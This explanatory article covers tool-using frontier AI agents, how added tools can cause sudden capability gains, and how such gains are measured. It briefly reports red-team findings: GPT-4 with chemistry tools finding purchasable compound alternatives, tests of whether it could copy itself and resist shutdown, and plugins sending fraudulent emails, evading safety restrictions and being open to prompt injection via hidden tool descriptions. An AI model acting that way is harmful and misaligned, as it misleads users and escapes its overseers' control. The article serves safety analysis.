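# Releasing frontier AI models that can use tools, and the risk of sudden gains in capability

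## What does it mean to give a language model tools, and where did the worry come from?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text in reply to what a user types. Since 2023, developers have routinely connected these models to tools, meaning external software or equipment that the models can use. Tools include web browsers, databases, email accounts, code interpreters (programs that run computer code) and robots in chemistry laboratories.

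Tools complicate the release of a model because, after the developer has tested it and judged it safe enough to release, other people keep building new tools and attaching them to it for as long as it is in use. The resulting system may do things that the model could not do when it was tested, and some of them may be dangerous. Researchers and AI companies disagree about how often this happens, how large the gains are and what developers should do about it.

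### One tool call, step by step

Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company, which develops ChatGPT, trained GPT-4, its strongest model at the time. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next token in a document, then adjusted it using human feedback.

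OpenAI conceded in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), its announcement of the first add-on tools for ChatGPT, that a language model by itself can only "emit text". The text may contain good instructions for booking a flight, but another program has to carry them out.

That other program is the scaffold. It passes the model instructions, runs its tool calls, returns the results and stores its notes. Some writers call it a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sums up an agentic model as a language model plus a harness.

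Suppose a user asks how much a $2,350 laptop costs in euros today. The model's training data cannot include today's exchange rate, but the scaffold is connected to a currency service.

1. The scaffold puts a description of the tool in front of the user's question. The description gives the tool's name, say `exchange_rate`, and explains in ordinary language what the tool does and which inputs it needs.
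2. The model generates text as usual. With that description in view, the likeliest continuation is a request in a fixed format, such as `exchange_rate(from="USD", to="EUR")`.
3. The scaffold recognises the format, pauses the model and sends the request to the currency service. The model plays no part in this step.
4. The service returns a number, say 0.86, and the scaffold adds it to the text.
5. The scaffold runs the model again on the longer text. The next output may be the answer, 2,021 euros, or it may be a second request, perhaps to a calculator.

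The model itself only produces text, and the effect of that text depends on the scaffold. A line requesting a bank transfer, for example, moves money only if the scaffold is connected to a bank.

The prompt includes the tool's description as well as the question, so nobody needs to retrain a model to give it a new tool. To make an early ChatGPT plugin, a developer wrote a short file containing a description for the model, and ChatGPT's software added that description to the prompt whenever a user had switched the plugin on.

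### From one call to an agent

An agent is a model in a scaffold that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own tool calls. The loop above is enough to make one. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest suitable laptop, and the scaffold offers a search engine, a browser and a payment service. The model may first output a search. The scaffold adds the results to the text, the model outputs a request to open one of the pages, and about twenty calls later the scaffold submits an order. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. The scaffold also has to keep the notes, because the model retains nothing between runs.

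OpenAI tells developers that prompting a model gives them only its "trained intelligence", while a model that can use a computer can also run services, fetch data from other programs and produce files such as spreadsheets.

Researchers were building such systems well before the public heard of them. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, trace them back to WebGPT, an OpenAI model that browsed the web to gather evidence for its answers, and to Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model with a calculator and a translator. ReAct came next. In this method, the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, and each result shapes the next step. ReAct required only a suitable prompt and no retraining, so anyone with access to a strong model could try it. But agents that ran on prompts alone were slow and expensive, and they tended to fail on long tasks.

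From 2023, researchers increasingly trained models to use tools. In Toolformer, for example, the model inserted tool calls into its own training text and learned from the result. Later projects used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for sequences of calls that end in success. Some of the work that Hu and colleagues review focuses specifically on tools that were absent from the model's training. A model that can handle such tools can use a new one as soon as somebody supplies a readable description of it.

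### Gains that come after training

Tools and scaffolds are post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its main training. Other examples are fine-tuning (a shorter round of further training on selected examples) and better prompting. Most enhancements cost very little compared with the original training run, and people outside the developer's company can apply many of them.

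A capability jump is a large increase in what a system can do over a short time or after a small change. One possible source is a capability overhang, which is ability that a model already has but nobody has yet discovered or used. For example, if a model can operate laboratory software competently on the first day someone connects it, the connection has mostly revealed an ability the model already had. People disagree about whether early release keeps overhangs small by letting people find these abilities a few at a time.

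The developer's control over how a model is used also depends on who holds the model. A model has open weights if its developer has published its parameters, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. With a closed model, every step of an agent's loop passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor the traffic, change the model or cut off a user. If the weights are open, anyone can build a new tool for the model without permission, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

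### The spring of 2023

The worry about tools took its present form within a few weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023. OpenAI had given about 50 outside academics and experts early access as a red team, a group that probes a system for dangerous faults. Each of them spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, according to *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023) in the *Financial Times*.

One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools that covered the scientific literature, molecule databases, suppliers' catalogues and synthesis planning. The task was to find compounds similar to a known one and identify an alternative that a person could buy. The tester started with a harmless example, a leukaemia drug, and GPT-4 with these tools found alternatives for sale. OpenAI warned that someone could do the same with dangerous compounds.

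The same report says that when red-teamers questioned GPT-4 without tools about weapons-related chemistry and biology, its answers were often too vague to use or contained errors that would have set an attacker back. The chemistry tools let the model look up much of what it was liable to get wrong.

The exercise showed that the combination was possible, but it is weak evidence of how much the combination helped. OpenAI described it as an illustration and gave no success rate and no comparison with a chemist using the same databases by hand. A specialist had also chosen the tools and written the instructions. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester and a member of the red team, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 with similar add-ons to look into a harmful compound, and that he saw "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry". Murgia reports that OpenAI used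 the findings to keep such results out of the public version.

OpenAI concluded from the exercise that developers should test powerful models "in context" and build them with a margin of safety, because people use models as parts of larger systems that include tools, organisations and other people. The margin of safety matters because testers cannot try a model with tools that do not exist yet. Some researchers call this the unexpected capabilities problem.

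A second test in the report came closer to a modern agent. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. The group then tested whether this program, given a little money and a rented server, could earn more money, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down. It was ineffective at these tasks. But the group had worked with earlier versions of the model and could not fine-tune them. The version OpenAI released was better at solving problems and had a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once). OpenAI accepted that a reliable judgement would need further experiments on the final model.

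On 23 March 2023, nine days after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins. The first partners included the travel company Expedia, the grocery service Instacart and Zapier, which links thousands of other applications. OpenAI itself supplied a browser that could retrieve pages but not submit forms, and a code interpreter that ran in an isolated environment with no internet access. The company's red-teamers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and carry out prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model processes. OpenAI cited these findings as one reason for opening access gradually. This was an early case of staged release, in which a developer makes a model or some of its functions available in steps, to wider groups or with fewer limits each time.

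The red-teamers Murgia interviewed were particularly concerned about plugins. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, said GPT-4 was "frozen", with no memory and no further learning, and asked what would happen once it could access the internet. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, feared a world in which humans were "out of the loop", and wanted much stronger safety evaluations first.

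A good reply to this was that programmers could already connect GPT-4 to whatever they liked through OpenAI's programming interface, so plugins allowed nothing strictly new. That was true for skilled users, but plugins spared everyone else the programming. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to call plugins at suitable moments, which an outsider could only approximate with a clever prompt.

Programmers soon proved the point about the interface. On 30 March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, published Auto-GPT. A user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 break it into smaller tasks and work through them using web browsing and files, without waiting for further commands. A similar program, BabyAGI, appeared at about the same time. By 12 April more than 33,000 people had starred Auto-GPT on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, according to Know Your Meme. Fortune (2023)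 reported on both programs when they were only weeks old and remarked on how quickly new risks were arriving along with new products. One user soon gave a copy of Auto-GPT, named ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity, but it made no progress.

That April, Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), argued that these crude programs deserved attention. Herd called the models inside them "agentized" and argued that the loop adds functions that human thought relies on and a bare language model lacks: choosing the next task, checking progress, and remembering what has already happened. Herd expected these additions to greatly raise a model's effective intelligence.

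For release, the most important step in the argument is that building an agent took little effort. BabyAGI had taken about three days to build, and GPT-4 had written its code. If a first version was that easy to make, improvements would probably be easy too, and they would come from thousands of hobbyists and start-ups, with no new model from any laboratory. Herd thought that the internet would be full of such agents within a year, some of them with malicious goals. Herd also thought these agents could be easier to direct and inspect than other designs, because they take their goals and write down their intermediate steps in English.

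Herd admitted that the existing programs were limited and error-prone, and presented the argument as a forecast. People who tried the programs agreed that they made many errors, and found that they went off task even on jobs such as writing a series of blog posts from a list. One user suspected that in ordinary conversation people correct the model far more than anyone notices. Another critic went further and argued that if GPT-4 could plan over many steps, even a clumsy loop should have revealed the ability, so Auto-GPT's failure was evidence against the whole approach. Defenders answered that a few weeks was a short trial, that the way the programs handled memory could make a large difference, and that a model trained for the loop would do better than one only given instructions.

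The defenders have turned out to be mostly right, though wide use of agents took longer than a year to arrive. Judging by the history that Hu and colleagues give, agents became dependable as developers trained new models to use tools, not because of the loop alone. This matters because a developer can test for gains in its own new model before releasing it, whereas a gain from an outsider's weekend project comes after those tests are over.

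### Ordinary tool use in late 2026

ChatGPT plugins did not last. At OpenAI's developer event in October 2025, the software developer Willison noticed that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, left plugins out when he listed its earlier attempts to connect ChatGPT to other software. The idea survived as an open standard. OpenAI had predicted in the plugins announcement that open standards would emerge for connecting applications to AI models, and the one that prevailed came from a competitor.

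Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol on 25 November 2024. Until then, developers often had to write a separate connector for each pair of model and tool, so five models and a hundred tools could require 500 connectors. Under a common protocol, each model and each tool needs only one interface, or 105 in all.

The protocol standardises the tool call described above. Whoever offers a tool runs a small program called a server. The agent's software requests a list of tools from the server, which returns a description of each one in ordinary language and the format for calling it. The software passes this information to the model, forwards any request the model produces to the server, and inserts the result into the conversation.

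OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google announced support the following month. In December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software. By mid-2026 developers had reportedly put more than 10,000 servers into production. Once someone has written a server, any agent that supports the protocol can use it, whichever company made the agent's model and even if the model came out before the tool.

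This kind of openness creates security risks. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how an attacker could hide instructions in the text that describes a tool, where the model would process them but the user would never see them. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency concluded that the protocol had spread faster than its security had developed.

Consumers mostly encounter tools through personal agents. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, filled in web forms and placed orders in a browser that OpenAI ran. VentureBeat reported that Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, could also draw on connected applications. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, which its *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across the applications its user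 chooses to connect. The document also describes a separate check before a dot acts.

OpenAI's Dots can act without waiting for a command. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from OpenAI, describes a dot that detects a price cut on a television its user bought weeks earlier, looks up the shop's price-matching policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots from subscribers paying 100 dollars a month to those paying 20, and to users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) names Meta's Muse and an assistant from the start-up Instinct as rivals.

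OpenAI's March 2023 browser could not submit a form. A dot can send email and make purchases if its user grants access, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that it can now sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords. The reasons given for a gradual launch have also changed. For plugins, OpenAI cited its red team's findings. Altman told Ortiz that Dots were limited at first because they need a great deal of computing power and because a small launch would show how people use them.

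OpenAI has changed both Dots and ChatGPT since that launch. On 27 October 2026 it connected ChatGPT to Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar, so ChatGPT can search a user's messages and change appointments. In November, Forlini reports, the company began sending different tasks from Dots to different underlying models.

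## How can adding a tool produce a sudden gain?

Most new tools make an AI agent a little more useful. Occasionally, though, adding one tool lets an agent usually succeed at a task it had always failed, even though the model hasn't changed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools available. The comparison explains why tools help, but it takes some arithmetic to show why the gain can be sudden.

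### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an agent has to organise a school trip to a museum. The job takes 20 steps, such as finding a free date, looking up trains, reserving places and writing to parents, and a mistake in any of them spoils the trip. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing a job of n steps is p^n.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Number of steps at which the chance of finishing drops below half |
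|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of s is roughly ln(s)/ln(p). Raising p from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress seem to be slowing while the length of task a model can handle is growing fast.

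A step that the agent cannot do at all has a more drastic effect, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. If the agent is 99% reliable on 19 of the 20 steps but has no way to look up train times, it never finishes. If it is then given a timetable service that it can use equally reliably, its chance of finishing rises to 82%. The agent could already do the other 19 steps, but this didn't show in its results until it had the timetable service.

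### Four ways a tool changes the result

A tool can produce a sudden gain by supplying a step that the model is missing. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) formalizes this by comparing a model that can only produce text with one connected to a code interpreter. Its main theorem is that, for some families of problems, the model with the interpreter can reach every solution the text-only model can, plus solutions that the text-only model would practically never produce. The theorem does not prove that such problems are common among the tasks people care about.

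Other tools check work, so that the agent can correct an error before building on it. Lean is a program that verifies formal mathematical proofs. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) describes systems in which a model writes a proof, Lean tests it, and the model uses the result to revise the proof. Checking can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long task. Suppose each of the 20 steps of the school trip succeeds 90% of the time, and a checker catches every failure and allows one fresh attempt. A step now fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time, so the chance of finishing all 20 steps rises from 12% to 82%. Few checkers are that thorough. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement it proves matches the intended question.

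Memory and delegation let a system attempt longer tasks. A model working alone keeps all its earlier output in its context, and it becomes less reliable as that text grows. A scaffold can store the notes elsewhere and give each part of the task to a fresh copy of the model, with only the information that part requires. One copy might deal with the parents' replies while another plans the trains. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, attributes success on long tasks partly to the software that preserves the state of the work and detects or repairs errors.

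Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested an extreme form of delegation on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero. Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. They sampled answers until one led by a set number of votes, and discarded malformed replies because a garbled format suggested that the reasoning had gone wrong too. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without error, using relatively small models.

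Voting helps for much the same reason as retrying. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k), where k is the required lead. With p at 99% and a lead of four votes, a wrong move gets through about once in 96 million moves. That gives roughly a 99% chance of finishing the puzzle, compared with practically none for a single unchecked run. But the puzzle suited the method unusually well because its steps are obvious in advance. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system should divide up a task that nobody has already divided. They also concede that a short computer program can solve the puzzle, so a code interpreter would have been a much cheaper tool.

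Finally, one tool's output can make another tool useful. Sinha and colleagues give the example of booking a flight, where the agent looks up times, baggage rules and reviews, combining each result with what it already has until it can choose. A booking service is of little use until a search tool has found the flights, and the search tool can't book them. If a task requires both tools, adding either one alone leaves the chance of success at zero, and adding the other then produces the entire gain. Someone who tested each tool separately would conclude that neither helped, and the number of combinations to test grows much faster than the number of tools.

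### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula p^n assumes that every step is equally reliable, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real agents.

Agents do recover from mistakes, and they have become better at it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, read transcripts of failed runs by an agent built on GPT-4 and by a later agent. The older agent tended to repeat an action that had failed, while the later one was markedly better at adapting. To the extent that agents recover, p^n underestimates their chance of completing long tasks.

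A model's accuracy on a single step can overstate how well it will do on a long task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, and found that the more errors the record contained, the more errors the model went on to make. Bigger models were just as susceptible, but models trained to reason at length before answering were not, which suggests that a change in training can remove one kind of failure on long tasks.

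Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to fail together. METR runs its agents several times on each task. In its data, 83% of these sets of runs are all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. A second attempt therefore usually helps less than in the calculation above, because the agent often fails again for the same reason. Nguyen and Fithian had observed this agreement between runs, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses it to study how agents fail.

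*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for every minute that a task would take a human. On this model, an agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model fits if a task consists of many subtasks and the agent has to succeed at all of them.

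Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton found that a falling rate fitted the data better for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. Zhao has since proved that this kind of data cannot show whether the failure rate falls during a task. Some tasks are easy for their length, and these make up a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer. The average failure rate can therefore seem to fall even if the rate within each task is constant or rising. In Zhao's experiments, two open reasoning models made more errors on the same opening steps when those steps were part of a task twice as long, largely because the prompt was longer.

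So p^n shows why small changes can have large effects, but it is a poor way to forecast a particular agent's success rate. The uncertainty is greatest where people need high reliability. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but their estimates of the length of task that an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

### Why a tool may work only with the next model

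In the school trip example, an agent can't finish the task without the timetable. If the agent is 90% reliable on each step, adding the timetable raises its chance of finishing from zero to 12%, so the school will still organise trips by hand. If a new model raises reliability to 99% per step, adding the same timetable raises the chance from zero to 82%. The jump to 82% requires both the new model and the timetable.

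The model also has to be able to use the tool. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) sorts the failures of frontier models on realistic tasks into five levels. Correct tool calls are the most basic, followed by planning, adapting when a plan fails, keeping track of the actual situation, and common-sense reasoning. A model gains nothing from the timetable service if it sends a garbled date, and little if it reads the times correctly but cannot plan around them. These abilities overlap and develop together, so the levels are more useful for diagnosing failures than for predicting what a model will learn next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a competent agent needs software around the model, but that the software is not enough. In 2023, for example, Auto-GPT's users had a working loop, but the model running in it kept losing track of what it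 was doing.

The best-known recent example is programming. In January 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, felt like they had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", and that many much harder coding problems had suddenly come within reach. In a May talk, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) said coding agents had gone from "often-work to mostly-work". Willison attributed the change to reinforcement learning, which OpenAI and Anthropic had used for most of 2025 to train their models to write better code, especially inside their own scaffolds, Codex and Claude Code. *November Inflection* (2026), on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also credits the combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code.

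These are experienced programmers' impressions, not measurements, but the arithmetic makes them plausible. If reliability per step rose from 96% to 99%, success on a 20-step job would go from 44% to 82%. Users might notice an even sharper change. People have little reason to use an agent for real work while fixing its mistakes takes longer than the time it saves. Once it saves them time overall, they can hand over a large share of their work within weeks. By 24 November 2026, Willison was writing about three such inflection points in twelve months.

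Poor results from a tool with today's model are therefore weak evidence of how well the same tool will work with the next one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of groups of cooperating agents, recommends testing each new model on anything that earlier agents were found unable to do.

### Are the jumps produced by the scoring?

Some researchers doubt that abilities appear suddenly, a dispute that began with models that had no tools. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. It also warned that giving credit only for exactly correct answers could make gradual improvement look sudden.

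*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) developed that warning into a general objection. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and p rises smoothly as models grow. All-or-nothing scoring gives credit only if every digit is right, so the score on a five-digit answer is about p^5, which stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

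Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the answers of GPT-3 family models to arithmetic problems by counting the wrong tokens, and the sudden jump in performance became a gradual improvement. They also wrote more test questions and found that small models that had appeared to score zero were doing better than chance. An earlier researcher had labelled some abilities as emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of these appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit.

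Later studies found leaps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through their training. On two sets of exam questions, performance began to improve only after the model's error at predicting text had fallen below a certain level, whether measured by continuous scores or plain accuracy. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that had learned addition from different random starting points. The models fell into two separate clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the statistics that Schaeffer and colleagues used. Their test would not count a leap if four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%.

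Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some reported leaps were illusory, but they did not rule out real ones, so these findings narrow their conclusion without overturning it.

The more important reply for safety is that some real outcomes are all-or-nothing. A four-digit sum with only the first digit wrong gets most of the partial credit but may be off by thousands. A burglar who opens four of a safe's five locks leaves with nothing. Meyerson and colleagues observe that many large tasks can tolerate a few errors, while some safety-critical systems cannot tolerate any. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best way to score a task may depend on what people want from it. If the harm occurs only when the whole task succeeds, all-or-nothing scoring measures the harm correctly, and a sudden rise in the score reflects a real rise in danger.

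The objection does mean that testers may be able to see such a leap coming. A tester who scores only complete runs will record zeros until the agent starts to succeed, but one who scores each step can watch reliability rise, or discover that the agent does 19 of the 20 steps well and lacks only the last. But testers can't use any scoring method to predict when somebody will supply the missing tool. Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth curves for performance plotted against model size, and a newly connected tool can change performance overnight at any size.

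Some harms do not require a reliable agent. If attempts are easy to repeat and failure has no consequences, an attacker with a 12% chance of success per attempt has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The agent is therefore dangerous long before it is dependable, and a later rise to 82% per attempt adds less risk than it seems to. However, retrying may help less than this calculation suggests, because METR's repeated runs tended to agree, and an agent that fails at a task once will often fail at it every time.

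### Smooth averages and abrupt tasks

Most recent measurements of agents show steady overall progress. METR's main measure is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. In its 2025 data, this length doubled about every seven months. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, from September 2026, calls the general trend "steady rather than sudden", although the same model can beat experts at one task and fail at a similar one.

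*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether newer models had made special progress on hard tasks. In METR's data, a single ability rising over time reproduced most of the apparent special progress, because models already did so well on the easy tasks that they had little room to improve there. The paper also examined 1,055 competitive programming problems that models attempt without a scaffold. Models released after September 2024 solved about 25% of the hardest problems, compared with the roughly 18% implied by their results on easier ones. This extra gain was real but modest, and it built up gradually.

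A smooth average can hide abrupt changes on individual tasks. METR's 2025 curve combined about 170 tasks, and if agents begin to succeed at different tasks at different times, the total will rise smoothly however sudden each change is. The unanimity of repeated runs is consistent with this, since it suggests that an agent at any given time nearly always solves many tasks and nearly always fails at many others. Anderljung and colleagues likewise wrote in 2023 that overall performance had tended to improve smoothly while specific abilities could improve quite suddenly. A smooth average therefore offers limited reassurance about any particular dangerous task.

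These trends also don't show how much of the progress comes from tools. As Meng and colleagues point out, testers nearly always run new models in new scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold can affect a score as much as the choice of model. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to keep the model fixed and change only what surrounds it. The researcher can then use the result to estimate a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement.

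## How large are the measured gains?

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing enhancements, because five extra points on a hard mathematics exam may represent much more progress than five on an easy quiz. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares enhancements by their compute-equivalent gains. This measure relies on the fact that models generally become more capable with more training compute, the amount of computation used to train them.

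### Compute-equivalent gain

The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C, using it as efficiently as possible, and measure the model's score without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute it would take to train a model that reaches this second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

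Suppose a model scores 40% on a mathematics test alone and 55% with a calculator. If it would need five times as much training compute to score 55% without the calculator, the calculator's gain on that test is 5.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement had beaten a larger model without it. The larger model's compute is then a lower bound for C′.

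Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned from tool calls inserted into its own training text and could use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations for Toolformer and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, or about 20 times as many. Because GPT-3 still scored lower, the gain from tools was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

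The gain was much smaller on other tests. On a set of question-answering tests, Toolformer beat a model trained with about seven times as much compute, so the gain there was above 7. Access to a translator did not significantly improve its translation, so the gain there was 1, which means no gain.

There are two estimates of the gain for WebGPT, OpenAI's early browsing model. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of people using a browser to answer questions. Using eight times as many demonstrations improved the answers more than increasing the model's size from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, and Davidson and colleagues put this gain at about 13. That comparison measures the value of extra training with the browser rather than of the browser itself. The second estimate includes best-of-n selection, in which the model writes several answers and a second model, trained on human preferences,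 picks one. On a test of truthfulness, browsing and selection together improved a 760-million-parameter model more than enlarging it to 175 billion parameters did, a gain above 220.

LATS is a scaffold that explores many sequences of actions and abandons the unpromising ones. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 prompted with only a few worked examples. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, so the gain was equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in training compute. But LATS tries five options at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each option, so each problem costs about 80 times as much to run.

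| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain on selected tests | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's five tools | above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT's browser training | about 13 on a question-answering test | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | about 9 on two mathematics tests | none | up to 10 |
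| A second model that rates 100 candidate solutions | above 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| The LATS scaffold | above 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 |

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues examined had gains above 5. The extra training typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. At that price, 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000, not counting the labour of developing the enhancement. A high running cost matters a great deal to a company with millions of users, but much less to somebody who needs the system to succeed once.

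### Why the estimates are rough

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative as a group. Researchers who publish a new technique tend to choose tests that suit it. The models in a comparison may also differ in more than their compute. Toolformer's base model, for instance, is from a different family than GPT-3, so differences in design and training data may explain part of Toolformer's advantage.

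The ratio can also be high because extra compute barely helps on a particular test, so any enhancement that does help seems equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. For Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, a simple extrapolation put the combined gain from fine-tuning and majority voting at 1.2 million on one mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues considered some of the extrapolated figures implausible.

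The gains also can't simply be multiplied together. If they could, combining Toolformer's tools with a model that rates candidate solutions would be equivalent to increasing training compute more than 500-fold. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish when several enhancements target the same task, but they had too few studies to measure this. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, later tried to estimate how fast the gains were growing. They also concluded that the data were insufficient, and called for experiments on combinations of enhancements and on tests of dangerous abilities.

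The ratio has no meaningful value for the most abrupt gains, where a tool supplies a step the model could not perform at all. No amount of training compute will give a model today's train times or let it run a program without a computer. The ratio works only for tools that improve a score the model could already achieve in part.

*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (October 2026) suggests more modest gains than Toolformer does. The experiment tested how well models of different sizes could find the parts of a codebase relevant to a task. The researchers recorded their hypotheses before the results came in. In one condition, agents had only text search, and in the other they also had tools that report how the code is organised. The paper reports that the extra tools raised accuracy from 11.4% to 21.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, but only from 28.9% to 31.4%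 for one with 32 billion. The small model with the extra tools still did worse than the large one without them.

The experiment also included a placebo set of tools that looked the same but returned different content. The comparison showed that the gain came from the information in the tools' output, not from having more tools available. Every agent could search text, so these results measure the value of better tools over basic ones. That is probably closer to a present-day agent's situation than a comparison with no tools at all.

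### The same model with and without tools

Developers of frontier models now publish scores for the same model with and without tools, usually in percentage points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports a very large gain from tools on Chartography, 100 tasks that involve reading specialised charts such as contour maps and wind roses, and a very small gain on ArXivMath, 49 problems drawn from recent mathematical research.

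Two sets of figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult questions written so that a quick web search would not answer them. The web page *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Anthropic's scores for Claude Mythos Preview, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* quotes DeepSeek's published scores for one of its open-weight models.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Source |
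|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | Anthropic |
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | Anthropic |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | LLM Reference |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | *Humanity’s Last Exam* |
| ArXivMath | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% | 93.9% | Anthropic |

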